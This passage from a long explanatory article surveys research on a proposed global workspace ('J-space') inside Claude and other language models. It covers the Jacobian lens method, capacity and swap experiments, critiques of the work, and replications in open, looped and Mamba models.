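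Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this core to human brain regions that earlier research had associated with a global workspace. Chandaria and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, count the core as evidence that language models integrate information. But the method reduces each head's output to its length, a single number per token, so two heads that wrote different content with the same strength would look identical. The ranking shows which heads in a model are more synergistic than others, but not how many dimensions they use or whether many readers receive the same content. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which supports the finding, notes that a full analysis of all the heads at once is intractable, so the researchers had to work pair by pair. This leaves out any information that is available only from three or more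 heads together.

### The stream as a medium

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, 2026) sets a stricter test for limited capacity. Only a fixed number of items may enter the workspace at each update, and each one must keep others from having comparable influence. When too many items compete, the system must choose among them by some priority, such as relevance to its goal. The residual stream as a whole fails this test because it accepts everything and becomes noisier when overloaded. Before Anthropic reported the J-space, Tait and colleagues found at most partial evidence of workspace dynamics in language models on their own, and stronger evidence in systems that add tools and memory.

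Calling the entire stream a workspace would also remove the distinction the theory is meant to explain. The stream carries grammatical information, the identity of the current token and intermediate results, including some information that only one later layer uses. If all of this counted as broadcast, almost everything one layer passes to another would be in the workspace.

The residual stream is better described as a medium that might contain a workspace. The workspace would be a set of directions that many layers read and that only a few contents occupy at a time. Measurements of the whole stream could easily miss it, since a set like the J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance. Proving that a model relies on such a set is also harder than in a network built to have a workspace. In He and Wu's small model, the broadcast was the only route between modules, so they could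 edit it and change only the information they intended. They point out that a candidate workspace inside a residual stream shares the stream with all the model's other computation, and the same information may still reach the layers that use it by another route.

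## How large is the workspace that Anthropic found inside Claude?

If a workspace takes up only a small part of a residual stream, researchers need a way to tell its directions from the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the fact that people can put the contents of conscious access into words. It identifies directions that make Claude more likely to say particular words, then tests whether activity along those directions also behaves like a workspace in other ways. Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

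### The Jacobian lens

A model's last layer is easy to interpret because the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts its vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. It works well near the end of the network but often gives nonsense further back, where the residual stream doesn't yet encode words along the same directions. The newer Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first converts the earlier vector into the last layer's format, then applies W_U.

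To find the translation, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the stream at one layer would affect the final vectors. If a tiny vector δ is added at layer ℓ and position t, the remaining layers process it, and the final vectors at t and all later positions shift slightly. If δ is small enough, the shift at position t′ is δ multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the change in the ith number of the final vector per unit of change in the jth number at layer ℓ.

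A Jacobian describes only one pair of positions in one prompt. The team therefore averaged over all starting positions, all positions from there onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U gives W_U J_ℓ, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. Each row, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in the stream at layer ℓ. Its dot product with the stream roughly measures how strongly the current activity disposes the model to say the corresponding token, now or later.

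Averaging separates this general disposition from how the model uses a concept in a particular prompt. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score for "France" by 0.4 in each of 100 contexts, and raises the score for "Paris" by 2 in the one context where the model has to name a capital. The average effect is 0.4 on "France" and 0.02 on "Paris", so the lens labels the direction "France", even though its largest effect in any one context was on "Paris".

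Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain why an average of local slopes can work as a readout. Let h be the vector at layer ℓ and y the average of the final vectors from that position onwards. The linear prediction of y from h with the smallest squared error has the slope

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. By a result of the statistician Charles Stein, the average Jacobian equals W* exactly if h has a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. For example, let h be a single number with y = h³, so that the local slope is 3h². If h is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average slope is 3, and so is the slope of the best-fitting line. If h is always close to +1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of only about 1.

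Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and a straight line cannot reproduce a curved relationship. In the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error were larger in layers further from the output. This could explain why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers. Another possible explanation is that those layers contain little that Claude could put into words.

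They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, so "now or later" often means soon. Others involve a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many others.

### A union of cones

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and weighted sums of them can typically produce any vector in the stream. If the J-space included all such sums, it would be the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore let each point in the J-space combine only k J-lens vectors, with k usually no more than 25, and don't allow negative weights.

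The points that one set of k vectors can produce under these rules form a cone. In three dimensions with k = 2, each cone is a flat wedge between two arrows from the origin. Ten arrows give 45 pairs and so 45 wedges, which can spread in every direction but have no volume. The J-space is the union of all such cones, one for every possible choice of k J-lens vectors. It is not a linear subspace, because adding points from two different cones usually gives a point outside all of them.

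Each cone in the J-space has at most 25 dimensions, but the cones point in different directions, so the J-space as a whole has more than 25. The team measured what fraction of the stream's dimensions is needed to capture a given share of the variance among the J-lens vectors. The fraction was small in the early layers and rose sharply about a third of the way through the model. After that point, the vectors span most of the stream's dimensions. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude's stream, so nobody outside the company can convert this fraction to a number of dimensions.

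The researchers read the J-space contents of an activation by searching for the combination of k J-lens vectors closest to it. That combination is the activation's J-space part, and the rest is the remainder. Because the vectors overlap, several combinations may fit almost equally well, so any list of active vectors is an approximation.

### From the first third to the last few layers

The J-space exists at every layer, but its contents behave like those of a workspace only from about layer 38 to layer 92, on a scale from 0 to 100. At the start of this range, the readout concentrates on a few tokens, and the same token starts to rank first across several neighbouring positions. After layer 92, the readout mostly shows the next token.

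In one prompt, Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top token was "orange" over a range of layers, and "imagine" and "thinking" also appeared. In the final layers, the top token was "edly", the next piece of the word Claude was copying.

### Twenty-five directions, six words or one topic

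Gurnee and colleagues counted the active directions by reconstructing an activation from J-lens vectors, added one at a time. They stopped when the next J-lens vector improved the fit less than the next vector from an equally large set of random directions. The median count was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 throughout the workspace layers. At that count, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than the random directions did.

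Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the J-space holds "a few dozen concepts at a time". The research paper gives a more careful count, of vectors rather than concepts, since several vectors can represent one concept together. After Claude had read only the word "shark", its readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

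To count items instead, the team gave Claude lists of 80 words separated by commas. A word counted as present at a comma if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those Claude had read so far were present at any comma, no matter how far into the list it was. In a single layer, one or two were present.

When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present in the J-space after Claude had read only the first few. Claude can't have been remembering words it had not yet read, so the researchers conclude that the J-space was representing the category through its members. A change of topic clears the J-space more than the passage of text does. When a list of eight animals continued with colours, a single colour word pushed out most of the animals, but within a category, words stayed present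 long after Claude had read them.

| Sense of "narrow" | Measurement | Result in the workspace layers |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | J-lens vectors that improve the fit more than random directions | about 25 |
| Items | unrelated list words present | about six over the whole band, one or two in one layer |
| Dimensions | share of the stream that J-lens vectors span | most of it |
| Share of activity | variance explained beyond random directions | at most 10% |
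| Bandwidth | bits per position or per second | not measured |

The list results allow a rough estimate of the missing bit count. Choosing six words from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 70 bits, and choosing one or two takes 13 to 26. Choosing 25 directions freely from 100,000 would take 332 bits, but the directions in Claude clearly don't combine freely, since "whale" and "ocean" become active along with "shark".

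In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache had already suspected that describing every content in single output tokens inflates the count, and suggested that the J-space might hold a single "state of mind" or context. In a later note, they cite the list experiment as evidence that it holds only a few coherent ideas. If they are right, its capacity is much closer to the three or four items of human working memory than the figure of 25 suggests.

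The type of task also affects what can be present in the workspace together. In another experiment, Claude copied a sentence while concentrating on two things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, their words appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When one was a concept and the other was the calculation 3² − 2, a token that had one also had the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The answer to the calculation came near the top of the readout in 72% of trials, down from 95% when Claude had only the calculation to do. Dehaene and Naccache take this moderate drop as a sign of limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of people.

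All these counts describe one token position. A passage of 500 tokens leaves 500 sets of J-space contents in each layer, which later positions can still read through attention. Gurnee and colleagues point out that human working memory has no such lossless record, so Claude's workspace has less need to keep its contents active.

The J-lens may also miss part of the workspace, because it has vectors only for single tokens. In one test, "blackmail" showed up only as the fragment "black". The researchers therefore trained another tool on Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens, which describes an activation with whole phrases. Its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that gives every direction equal weight. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% for the J-space, and at most positions the phrases just predicted upcoming text. Still, a lens with a larger vocabulary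 might find more of the workspace than the J-lens does.

### A small part with most of the influence

The J-space could still be the part of the activations that matters, even though it accounts for only a tenth of their variance. To test this, the team edited the J-space and observed the effects. In a swap, they measured how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 units of "ant" would have 0.2 units of "spider" and 3 units of "ant" after the swap.

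In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", Claude named rugby. On its own, this is unsurprising, because they had derived the J-lens from effects on output. A representation of rugby outside the J-space might have worked just as well.

They therefore obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the stream just before Claude answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

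A second experiment tested reasoning, where the lens vectors are less certain to have an effect. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the spider without naming it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 prompts of this kind, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken step from other prompts that implied the same thing, and again split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 10–15% of the variance.

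| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row reports a test of whether the remainder acts independently of the J-space. Later layers can detect a concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this by holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

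The vector for "spider" might also have contained some of the answer "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same depth. But the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, so Claude seems to represent the animal first and then use it to work out the number.

In the naming experiment, the team scaled all the edits to the same size. The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance, so it is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the scaling made it stronger than usual relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the effects of equally strong edits, not how much each part contributes in ordinary use.

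To test more directly how Claude ordinarily uses the J-space, the researchers removed its contents by deleting activity along the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens Claude was likely to say next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for summarising and translating fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Claude could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before.

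### Counting characters without access to the count

Information can guide Claude's behaviour without entering the J-space. In one experiment, Claude had to continue a text with lines of roughly constant width, which required keeping track of how many characters were in each line. It broke its lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared among the top J-lens tokens. Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

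When Claude was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions, and it answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". When Claude had to give only the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never had to say a number. It answered "F", for "forty-six", and the swap changed this to "S". Results for 11 passages followed the same pattern. In every case, the count was available to the layers that place line breaks, but it entered the J-space only when Claude had to report it or do something new with it.

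Information can also be in the J-space without the current task depending on it. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. With "Spanish" swapped for "French" in the J-space, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Information in the J-space is available to many processes, but a practised process may still get it from elsewhere.

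The J-space may hold something closer to a label than to the full representation of a thing. The researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but moved a measure of the property itself, taken outside the J-space, by no more than about one standard deviation. Text that really had the property moved that measure by three to six standard deviations, sometimes without bringing the property's name into the J-space. Broadcasting the word "python" takes few bits, and the details that make code Python can stay outside the J-space.

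### One edit and many readers

Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts that ask for different facts, to test whether many parts of the model can use the same content. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude uses one shared representation to answer all these questions, since an edit to one of several separate copies might have changed only one answer.

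The full test used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. This happened in 42 of the 48 trials about countries but in none of the 48 about numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them along directions that the J-lens doesn't find.

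With double-strength swaps, 101 trials succeeded. Doubling removes twice as much of the old concept and adds twice as much of the new one. In the spider and ant example, the activation would end up with −2.6 units of "spider" and 5.8 of "ant", amounts that may never occur naturally. The extra successes show that more readers respond to the direction if the signal is strong enough, but they don't show that those readers use it at its normal strength.

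The model's weights also amplify J-space contents more than the other directions tested. The team fed single directions into the feedforward network of the next layer and measured the size of the output. In the workspace layers, the output for J-lens vectors rose to roughly ten times the output for random directions. The output for the directions in which individual neurons write stayed about the same as for random directions. The team tested each direction alone, so the amplification could differ when other contents are present.

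The researchers also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions written by neurons in neighbouring layers. A J-lens vector was the best match for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and 60–65% within them. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

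### Relay heads and the case for compactness

Only attention heads can carry content to later positions. The team looked for heads that pass J-lens vectors on strongly and keep them distinct, so that the vector for "France" still points towards "France" at the new position. They selected the best 1% of heads in the workspace layers, which passed on J-lens vectors much better than the best heads for other sets of directions passed on those directions. One comparison set was the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them.

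Switching these relay heads off disrupted the J-space more than it disrupted the output. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-space tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when the researchers switched off the same number of random heads. Claude's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But switching off the relay heads greatly reduced how often Claude later reported a concept that the researchers had planted in the J-space while it was reading a question, from 54% to 9%.

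The relay heads are concentrated in the first half of the workspace layers. Within the workspace, the J-lens vectors have their lowest effective rank there, meaning they spread over the fewest dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a single head can therefore carry a larger share of the J-space in those layers.

An attention head's matrices are fixed after training, so they have to work for any concept that might become active. If they could change with each input, a head that passes on 128 numbers would have plenty of room for the 25 or so active J-lens vectors. With fixed matrices, such a head could carry about 13% of the space without loss if the J-lens vectors were spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, and about 3% if they were spread evenly over 4,000. It could carry more directions only by letting them interfere with each other.

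Sparsity limits interference between active contents, while low dimensionality helps contents pass through a link narrower than the residual stream. Later layers at the same position read the full vector, so contents can reach them even if the J-space spans most of the stream's dimensions. Between positions, a few attention heads can relay everything more easily if the J-space spans fewer dimensions.

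This is the only result in the study that ties broadcasting to a small number of dimensions, and it is a correlation. Nobody changed the effective rank to see whether the relay heads would work worse. The relay heads could also sit in the early workspace layers because more layers can use content that arrives early. Even the lowest rank in the workspace is not low in absolute terms, since the J-lens vectors span most of the stream there too.

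### Half one country and half another

To look for something like ignition, the researchers gave Claude inputs that no ordinary text could contain. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of two countries, A and B:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

The input is purely country B at α = 0, purely country A at α = 1, and a blend in between. The researchers varied α in small steps for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for pure B and pure A. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the lens can't have produced the result.

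In the early layers, the position on the line changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, which is also where the workspace starts according to the other measurements, the activation stayed close to one end until α reached a threshold and then switched to the other. The transition sharpened mostly between layers 21 and 42. It was slightly sharper in the J-space part of the activation than in the rest, and it reached its sharpest point earlier there.

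An average can hide all-or-none responses, as in Sergent and colleagues' experiment with faint sounds, so the team also looked at individual sentences at the most ambiguous value of α. In the early layers, most activations lay near the middle of the line. Halfway through the model, the J-space parts had split into two groups, one near each country, while many of the remainders were still near the middle. Deeper in the workspace, the remainders had split too.

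The early layers preserve how much of each country went into the mixture, which could take many bits to specify. Along the line between the two countries, the later layers mostly keep only which country is dominant, which takes one bit. This loss of information is not specific to the J-space, because the rest of the activation ends up almost as divided.

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the study had not shown ignition. They now accept that the J-space quickly changes to an all-or-none representation of one possibility, but they still write in their commentary that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose showing a model images at different contrasts, to see whether J-space contents switch on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises gradually. The mixture of countries can't answer that question because it always contains a strong signal for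 some country. It tests how Claude chooses between two contents, whereas most ignition experiments in people test whether a faint content enters the workspace at all.

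## Do the findings in Claude hold up under criticism and in other models?

Anthropic defined the J-lens vectors by their effect on what Claude says, so it is not surprising that changing them changes what it says. Critics argue that much of the other findings also follows from this definition, or that the structure is real but isn't a workspace. Other researchers have repeated parts of the study on models whose weights anyone can download.

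### What follows from the definition

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the charge of circularity in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. He argues that if a theory counts a content as conscious because the model is disposed to report it, the theory is unfalsifiable, since its predictions and the reports that test them come from the same source and can never conflict. He also interprets Anthropic's finding of ignition simply as the model settling on one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt, and its finding of broadcast simply as later layers being more likely to use information that is easy to report.

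A related objection is that any model trained to predict its next output may develop such a structure. An AI researcher commenting on Hoel's essay argues that any network that must chain steps efficiently should keep a small set of readable directions for intermediate results, and that workspace theory adds no predictions beyond this.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reasons in much the same way but considers the finding important. Anthropic invited his review, which appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A model that answers a two-step question in one pass has to store the first result somewhere in the residual stream. If many circuits write and read the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. Nanda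 had suspected that such a "cognitive space" existed before Anthropic reported one. His argument gives a reason for a common format but doesn't explain why the capacity would be small.

Hoel's objection applies to some of the results in Claude much more than to others:

| Finding in Claude | Does it follow from how the lens works? |
|---|---|
| Swapping J-lens vectors changes what Claude names | yes |
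| Many later components respond to J-lens vectors | partly |
| Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes answers about the language, but not the language Claude writes in | no |
| The length of a line enters the J-space only when Claude has to report it or do something new with it | no |
| Swapping the animal works at earlier layers than swapping its number of legs | no |
| A mixture of two countries settles on one of them partway through the layers | no, the measurement doesn't use the lens |

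J-lens vectors have wide influence partly because of how researchers calculate them. By the chain rule, a token's vector adds up the effects of every path through the later layers to that token's score. A direction that 20 components pass on therefore tends to count for more than one that a single component passes on. Butlin and colleagues, whom Anthropic also invited to comment, point out that this selection could explain why the vectors have unusually broad effects, even if each vector produces them in its own way.

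The Spanish experiment is harder to explain by selection. If the lens only found the directions with the most control over output, the swap should have changed the language of Claude's next words, but it didn't.

Hoel directs his argument at a theory of consciousness. As a claim about function, the workspace hypothesis makes predictions that can fail, and some did. For example, swaps between numbers never produced the expected new answer.

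### What the controls rule out

Anthropic tested the relay heads against randomly rotated J-lens vectors, which were as crowded as the originals and spanned as many dimensions. Even the best heads for the rotated vectors passed them on much less well than the relay heads passed on the originals, so geometry alone doesn't explain the relay heads' performance. But the rotated vectors no longer have a large effect on output, so this control can't distinguish a workspace from a set of directions that researchers selected for their influence.

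The comparison with random heads shows that losing just any heads would not do the same damage. However, the team picked the relay heads because they carry J-lens vectors, so losing them would be expected to do some extra damage to the J-space. Butlin and colleagues add that the heads' scores are averages, so each head could reach its score by carrying only a fragment of the J-space.

A better comparison uses two sets of vectors from the same lens. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, took questions that the open model Qwen3.6-27B had answered correctly. When they removed the ten J-lens vectors that best described the activation at each position, 64% of the answers stayed correct. When they removed the vectors for ten random tokens instead, 97% stayed correct. Both sets are connected to output by definition, so that connection can't explain the difference.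 Part of the difference may reflect how much they removed, because deleting an inactive direction changes the activation very little.

### Blocks of layers in open models

Anthropic also presented a map of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three sharp blocks of layers: an input block, the workspace and an output block. The map shows how similar the J-lens vectors of any two layers are in their arrangement. For each layer, one lists the dot products between all pairs of vectors, after subtracting the average vector. If K_A and K_B are the resulting tables for layers A and B, their similarity is

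CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It equals 1 if the arrangement is the same, even if one set of vectors is a rotated copy of the other.

Researchers fit the lens separately at each layer, so nothing in the method forces neighbouring layers to agree. Hoel therefore regards the blocks as one of the few findings that could have turned out differently, and he thinks the result was different in other models. He cites an analysis of open models by someone at the company Prime Intellect that shows no sharp three-part structure, though he stresses that it is neither his own work nor an exact replication. Anthropic had noted that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that leaving out layers made the blocks look sharper than they are. It also described its boundary between workspace and output layers as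 "somewhat post-hoc".

In Qwen3.6-27B, Nanda found four or five overlapping bands, two or three of which made up the workspace. An improved lens showed two or three bands in total in the same model, so the number of bands depends on the lens as well as the model.

A workspace can broadcast without having sharp borders. Each layer has its own weights, so a concept's direction can drift from layer to layer as long as the components that read it in each layer respond to that layer's version. But without clear borders, any number reported for "the workspace layers" depends on which layers the researcher includes.

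### Working memory or workspace?

Izak Tait's *Working Memory or Global Workspace* objects to the name "global workspace". Tait argues that a global workspace needs parallel units that compete to submit information and receive the winning submission back, in a repeating cycle. A transformer has no such cycle, because information passes through its layers only once. Tait thinks the J-lens shows something closer to working memory, which keeps information stable while the layers process it.

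Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that "workspace" can cover. The weakest, for which they find the evidence strong, is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms for letting contents in and passing them on. Butlin and colleagues see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream connects specialised modules and sends them all the same information. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no evidence of clearly separated modules in Claude.

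The meaning of the size measurements depends on whether all accessible contents share one channel. If they do, researchers can ask how much fits into it. But if contents useful for arithmetic and contents useful for creative writing became accessible through separate mechanisms, the number of active J-lens vectors would be a total for several channels and wouldn't give the capacity of any of them. The best evidence for one channel is that Claude calculates somewhat less reliably when it also has to concentrate on a concept.

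A working memory should also keep its contents influential for some time. Elie Bakouch's *J-space, open models* tested this, but its results are exploratory because an AI agent ran most of the experiments with little supervision and Bakouch writes that he isn't an expert in the area. The agent nudged the residual stream at one position and measured the effect on later ones. At most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token. In passages of 128 tokens, the effect of a middle-layer nudge on Qwen3-1.7B seemed almost to level off, and after 96 tokens it was 56% as strong as after 12. In passages of 4,096 tokens, that ratio was only 26%, and the effect kept falling. Nudges to early layers faded more slowly than nudges to middle layers. This counts against a special store in the middle layers that holds contents over many tokens, though a transformer hardly needs one because it can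 look back at earlier positions.

### Transformers that repeat their layers

Tait's point about recurrence can be tested because some transformers run the same layers several times. Wang and Reid applied the J-lens to two of them. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. In these tests, Huginn-0125 runs a block of four layers 16 times and feeds the encoded input back in each time.

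| Test | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New item among the top five answers after a swap | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| New answer when one swap must work for different questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Model names a concept planted in its activations | most trials | never | 31% | never |

Both looped models thus have contents that researchers can read and edit. Huginn's 13% partly reflects a weak model, since it answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any edit. In Ouro, Wang and Reid had to maintain the swap in every loop after the first to reach 38%. When they made it in the second loop alone, the new answer appeared in 21% of trials, because later loops recomputed the original answer.

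Huginn recomputed its answer to a question from the input at each repetition, whereas ignited activity in the neuronal theory sustains itself. The answer stayed readable through all 16 repetitions when the input remained available. When Wang and Reid cut off the encoded input halfway, the answer's median rank in the readout went from 11 to 2,749 after one repetition, and soon to around 40,000, which is no better than chance.

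Results from the tests with mixed concepts also varied between models. In Qwen, the switch from one concept to the other took up about a tenth of the range of mixtures. In Ouro it took up more than half, though further training on reasoning narrowed it to a fifth. Huginn showed no sharp switch. Models with readable and editable contents therefore don't always respond in an all-or-none way.

### Contents in a recurrent state

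Mamba models have no attention with which to look back at earlier tokens. Each layer instead carries a state of fixed size from token to token:

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where xₜ is the new input, Aₜ determines how much of the old state remains and Bₜ how the input enters it. If A were always 0.9, about 35% of an input's contribution would remain after ten tokens. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to this state. They scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how near the top of the readout it placed a known intermediate concept.

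In Mamba-2, the state lens did better than the residual lens on all six kinds of task. On arithmetic with several operations, for example, it scored 0.80 against 0.46. In every Mamba model tested, combining the two lenses improved on the residual lens alone in at least five of the six tasks. A count of active directions in the residual stream would therefore miss some of the information available to these models.

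The causal results were weaker, with swaps redirecting answers only to a limited and variable extent. With an improved editing method, the models more often named the new concept when asked to report it. But in two-step questions they often gave the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it, as if a model asked for a country's capital had named the country. This would be expected if Hoel is right that the lens finds directions that make a model say a word, whether or not the model can reason with them.

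### Influence without report

Some of the activity outside the J-space affects a model's output even though the model can't report it. Pranav Viswanath tested this in Llama-70B by splitting the vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephant" into a J-space part and a remainder. He added one part to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. It named the concept when he used the J-space part and denied noticing anything when he used the remainder. A separate tool that describes activations in ordinary language identified the concept from the remainder almost every time. When Viswanath combined the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another, the model named only the first concept.

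The remainder raised the logarithm of the word's probability by 21, making the word about 1.3 billion times as likely. Since no probability can exceed 1, the word must have started with a chance of less than one in a billion, and it could still have been very unlikely after the increase.

Workspace theory predicts that unconscious information will influence behaviour, so these results are consistent with it, as was Claude's unreported character count. But they are evidence that J-lens readouts are not a complete record of what a model is using.

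Viswanath also found that the model's ability to report a concept rose smoothly as he included more J-lens directions in the J-space part, and he concludes that the workspace has no sharp edge. Some of this is expected because the J-lens vectors span most of the stream, so with enough of them almost nothing remains outside. Even so, the measured size of the J-space depends on where researchers stop adding vectors. His tests used artificial injections, and he hasn't yet shown the same division in contents that the model produces itself.

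### One word at a time

The J-lens has one vector for each token, and tokens match concepts poorly. Butlin and colleagues note that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may all have separate vectors, while "sheepdog" may have none, and nothing marks whether the dog is acting or being acted on. Counting active vectors can therefore count some concepts more than once and miss others.

The vocabulary can also determine what researchers find. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda and two students found phrases meaning "what does this mean" in the readout when the model processed puns, poetry and other ambiguous text. When they pushed activations away from the directions for these phrases, the model more often missed a pun or stopped rhyming. Deleting the directions had little effect, and they had chosen the few test prompts by hand, so they call the finding preliminary. A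 model with an English vocabulary could have similar contents that the lens can't show.

To study pictures, Huang and Wang built a lens that reads both the vision and the language parts of a model in the same output vocabulary. They represent a concept by a set of tokens instead of one. Editing a concept generally affected the model's reasoning more when they used larger sets, which is further evidence that one concept can occupy several J-lens vectors. They also found that concepts became readable early in a model's training, while the model became reliable at bringing up the ones a question called for only later. A concept can therefore be readable, which is what the lens selects for, without the selective access that workspace theory requires.

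### Better lenses

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents a version of the J-lens that reduces its errors in early layers by changing how it traces effects back through the model. One change is to how it handles the rescaling of the stream before each layer. Suppose the stream is the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and rescaling divides it by 5 to give (0.6, 0.8). Making the original vector slightly longer leaves the result unchanged, so the ordinary derivative in that direction is zero. The R-lens treats the 5 as a constant, so a longer vector has a proportionally larger effect.

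The R-lens also halves the derivatives where a layer multiplies two signals. If the signals are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its derivative gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the derivatives makes the credits add up to 6.

The R-lens often found concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. In one example, the word "sushi" brought up "Japan" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. The advantage grew with model size, so it matters more for larger models. The two smallest models, one of each architecture tested, showed no advantage in readouts. In nearly all the models, deleting a concept's R-lens direction also lowered accuracy on two-step questions more than deleting its J-lens direction did.

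The early layers therefore look emptier through the J-lens than they are. This alone doesn't show that the workspace starts earlier, because "Japan" could be readable at layer 2 without being available to many different processes. The test with mixed countries, which didn't depend on the lens, also placed the change in Claude well after the earliest layers.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a further improvement, the J++ lens, in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *Circuits Updates* (2026). The original lens weights every starting position equally, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps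 of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It still has one direction per token, so it can clean up the list of active words but can't add concepts that the vocabulary lacks.

### Replications with mixed results

Nanda and his students fitted their own J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B, using 25 passages instead of Anthropic's 1,000. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model named, and instructions to think about a concept had a moderate effect on the readout. They also found the expected hidden concepts in foreign-language prompts and misspelled words. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda thinks the cause may be mistakes in the experiment or a less capable model.

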